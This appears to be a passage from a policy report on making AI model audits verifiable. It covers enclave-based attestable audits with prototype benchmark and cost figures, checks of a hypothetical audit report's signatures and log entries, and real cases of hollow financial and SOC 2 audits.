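A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. The processor can also sign a hash of the software it has loaded, using a key that is built into the chip and never leaves it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect a test result to a model and then to the answers that customers receive. Their design has three steps:

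1. **Prepare.** If the model is too large for the enclave that will test it, another enclave compresses it and signs a record that links the hashes of the full model and the compressed copy.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends its weights and the auditor sends its tests, both encrypted. The enclave decrypts them, runs the tests, and signs a record that links the hashes of the model and the tests to the score. The record goes into a transparency log.
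3. **Use.** A customer's prompt goes to an enclave that has checked the hash of its model against the log. The enclave returns the answer with a signed record linking the model, the score, the prompt and the answer.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer can't train the model to pass the test because it never sees the questions. The last step also gives customers evidence of which model answered them, which a jointly signed hash doesn't provide.

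Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 compressed to four bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and compared it with the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU).

| | Compressed model in an enclave | Full model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
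| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (pieces of text) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave doesn't seem to have lowered accuracy. The same compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs outside the enclave, so the gap with the GPU comes mainly from compression and a shorter input limit.

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Running the enclave multiplies the cost by another 2.2, so the table's price for the enclave is about 48 times its price for the GPU. A million tokens would cost $58 in the enclave, which hardly matters for an audit of a model this small. The time matters more, because those tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

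The researchers expect enclaves on suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. In 2025, those enclaves couldn't combine several GPUs, so the largest models would not have fit. A developer could have a compressed copy audited instead, but the record from the first step proves only that the copy came from the full model, not that the two behave alike. They clearly differed on the knowledge test.

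Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware, in this case AWS. To reduce that dependence, Larkfield could repeat the audit on enclaves from three makers, and verifiers could require all three results to agree. If each enclave independently had a 1% chance of having been broken, the chance that an attacker could falsify all three results would be one in a million. But all three enclaves would have received Larkfield's weights, and the chance that at least one could leak them would be about 3%. Scher and Thiergart warn that current AI chips may not withstand a well-funded government.

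The chip's signature also doesn't identify the developer or the auditor. An impostor could put a well-behaved model through a genuine audit, get a valid record and present it as Larkfield's. So Larkfield still has to sign the model's hash with its company key, and Tarnbrook has to sign the hash of its tests. An enclave also can't interview staff or read meeting minutes, so it could replace only a small part of the compliance audit that Illinois requires.

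### One audit report, checked three ways

Suppose the Illinois agency receives a redacted audit report on Larkfield in March 2029. It appears to come from Tarnbrook, which the agency has never dealt with, and it includes a certificate and a signed list of hashes.

The agency hashes the passages, compares the hashes with the list and checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. It then confirms that an authority on its root list issued the certificate to Tarnbrook Audit. If Larkfield has rewritten a finding, that passage won't match its listed hash. An outsider who invents a whole report and signs it with their own key won't have a certificate in Tarnbrook's name.

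An impostor might get a certificate by registering a second company called Tarnbrook Audit in another state, as Ian Carroll did with the name Stripe. The certificate would be genuine, and the agency wouldn't know which register number to expect.

**Endorsements by other auditors.** The agency looks for at least five direct endorsements of the key from the developers and auditors who meet every year. Each endorsement names the register that lists the company and the company's number in it. The second Tarnbrook's key has no such endorsements. This step also catches an intruder who has broken into a certificate authority and issued a false certificate, because the auditors endorsed the real Tarnbrook's key, not the intruder's. An honest new auditor would also fail this check, so the agency should treat a failure as a reason to investigate.

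**The log entry.** A forged report signed with Tarnbrook's stolen key passes both of these checks. But Tarnbrook logs the hash of every report it issues and looks each morning for entries it didn't make. The agency rejects any report without an entry, so the thief has to log the forgery. Tarnbrook then sees the entry within a day and objects. The agency waits two days before relying on any report, which gives it time to hear the objection.

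The agency also looks for later entries. If Tarnbrook has corrected the report, the new entry contains the old version's hash, and the agency can ask Larkfield why it sent the old version.

| What is wrong with the report | Certificate | Endorsements | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield rewrote a finding | Caught | – | – |
| An outsider signed it with an uncertified key | Caught | – | – |
| Another company called Tarnbrook Audit signed it | Missed | Caught | – |
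| An intruder at a certificate authority certified a false key | Missed | Caught | – |
| A thief signed it with Tarnbrook's key | Missed | Missed | Caught if Tarnbrook is watching |
| Tarnbrook has since corrected it | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Tarnbrook never did the work | Missed | Missed | Missed |

An agency that receives one such report per developer per year could replace most of this with a phone call. It would get Tarnbrook's number from a source other than the report, perhaps another auditor, and call to compare hashes. The call would catch everything in the table except an audit that Tarnbrook never carried out. The automatic checks are more useful to a company that buys from hundreds of suppliers and can't phone all their auditors.

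### Genuine signatures on worthless reports

A large case of that last kind has already occurred in financial auditing. In May 2024, the SEC (2024), which regulates US securities markets, charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. On the owner's instructions, staff had copied the working papers from clients' earlier audits and changed the dates. The papers described planning meetings that had never happened. At least 75% of the filings that relied on the firm's work over two and a half years used audits or reviews that fell short of the required standards. The firm and its owner paid $14 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC permanently barred them from practising before it.

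BF Borgers had issued those reports, so if it had signed them digitally, the signatures would have verified and a public log would have listed them correctly. Timestamps on the working papers might not have helped either, because staff could have produced false papers at the expected times.

The 2026 allegations against Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security audits, involve an auditor's digital signature. Many of Delve's customers want a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses a company's security measures. Writing anonymously as a customer, DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the start-up had generated the auditors' conclusions before any auditor looked at the evidence. In a leaked collection of 494 SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts, DeepDelver found the same clumsy sentence about infrastructure in 493. All 259 reports of the type that covers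 a period of time gave identical test results, including a sentence with a missing word. When DeepDelver compared one customer's draft with the final version, the only difference was the auditor's digital signature.

Delve denied the allegations. In *Response to Misleading Claims*, it said that it doesn't issue reports, and that licensed auditors independently test each customer's measures and write the final opinion. It said similar wording was to be expected, because customers follow the same standards and the auditors supply templates. Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and said the company had fallen short of its own standards. Delve had removed some audit firms from its network, offered free repeat audits and stopped any automation that interacts with auditors' work. Kaushik also said that an attacker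 had stolen the company's data and mixed it with fabricated claims in a smear campaign.

The shared wording in the drafts is fairly weak evidence, since Delve openly supplies template-based drafts. Identical conclusions in finished reports would be much harder to explain, because auditors are supposed to test each company before reaching them. DeepDelver names only a couple of customers whose drafts and final reports matched, but says the others' matched too. If the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real testing, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

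The auditor's signature shows that the auditor accepted the text, which Delve doesn't deny. It can't settle the dispute because it doesn't show who wrote the conclusions or whether anybody tested anything.

DeepDelver found the pattern by comparing hundreds of reports, which a customer with a single report couldn't have done. From 2028, the Illinois publication rule will let outsiders compare AI audits the same way, at least for the passages that developers leave in. If Tarnbrook's reports on three rival developers contain identically worded findings, somebody will probably notice.

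For reports on a particular model, a regulator could also repeat some of the tests. Suppose Tarnbrook reports 200 test results and has made up 40 of them. If the regulator repeats 20 at random, it has about a 99% chance of picking at least one invented result. However, it may not recognise an invented result that is close to the true one, and Larkfield would have to give it access to the model. The regulator could then use the jointly signed hash to check that Larkfield had provided the weights Tarnbrook claimed to have tested.
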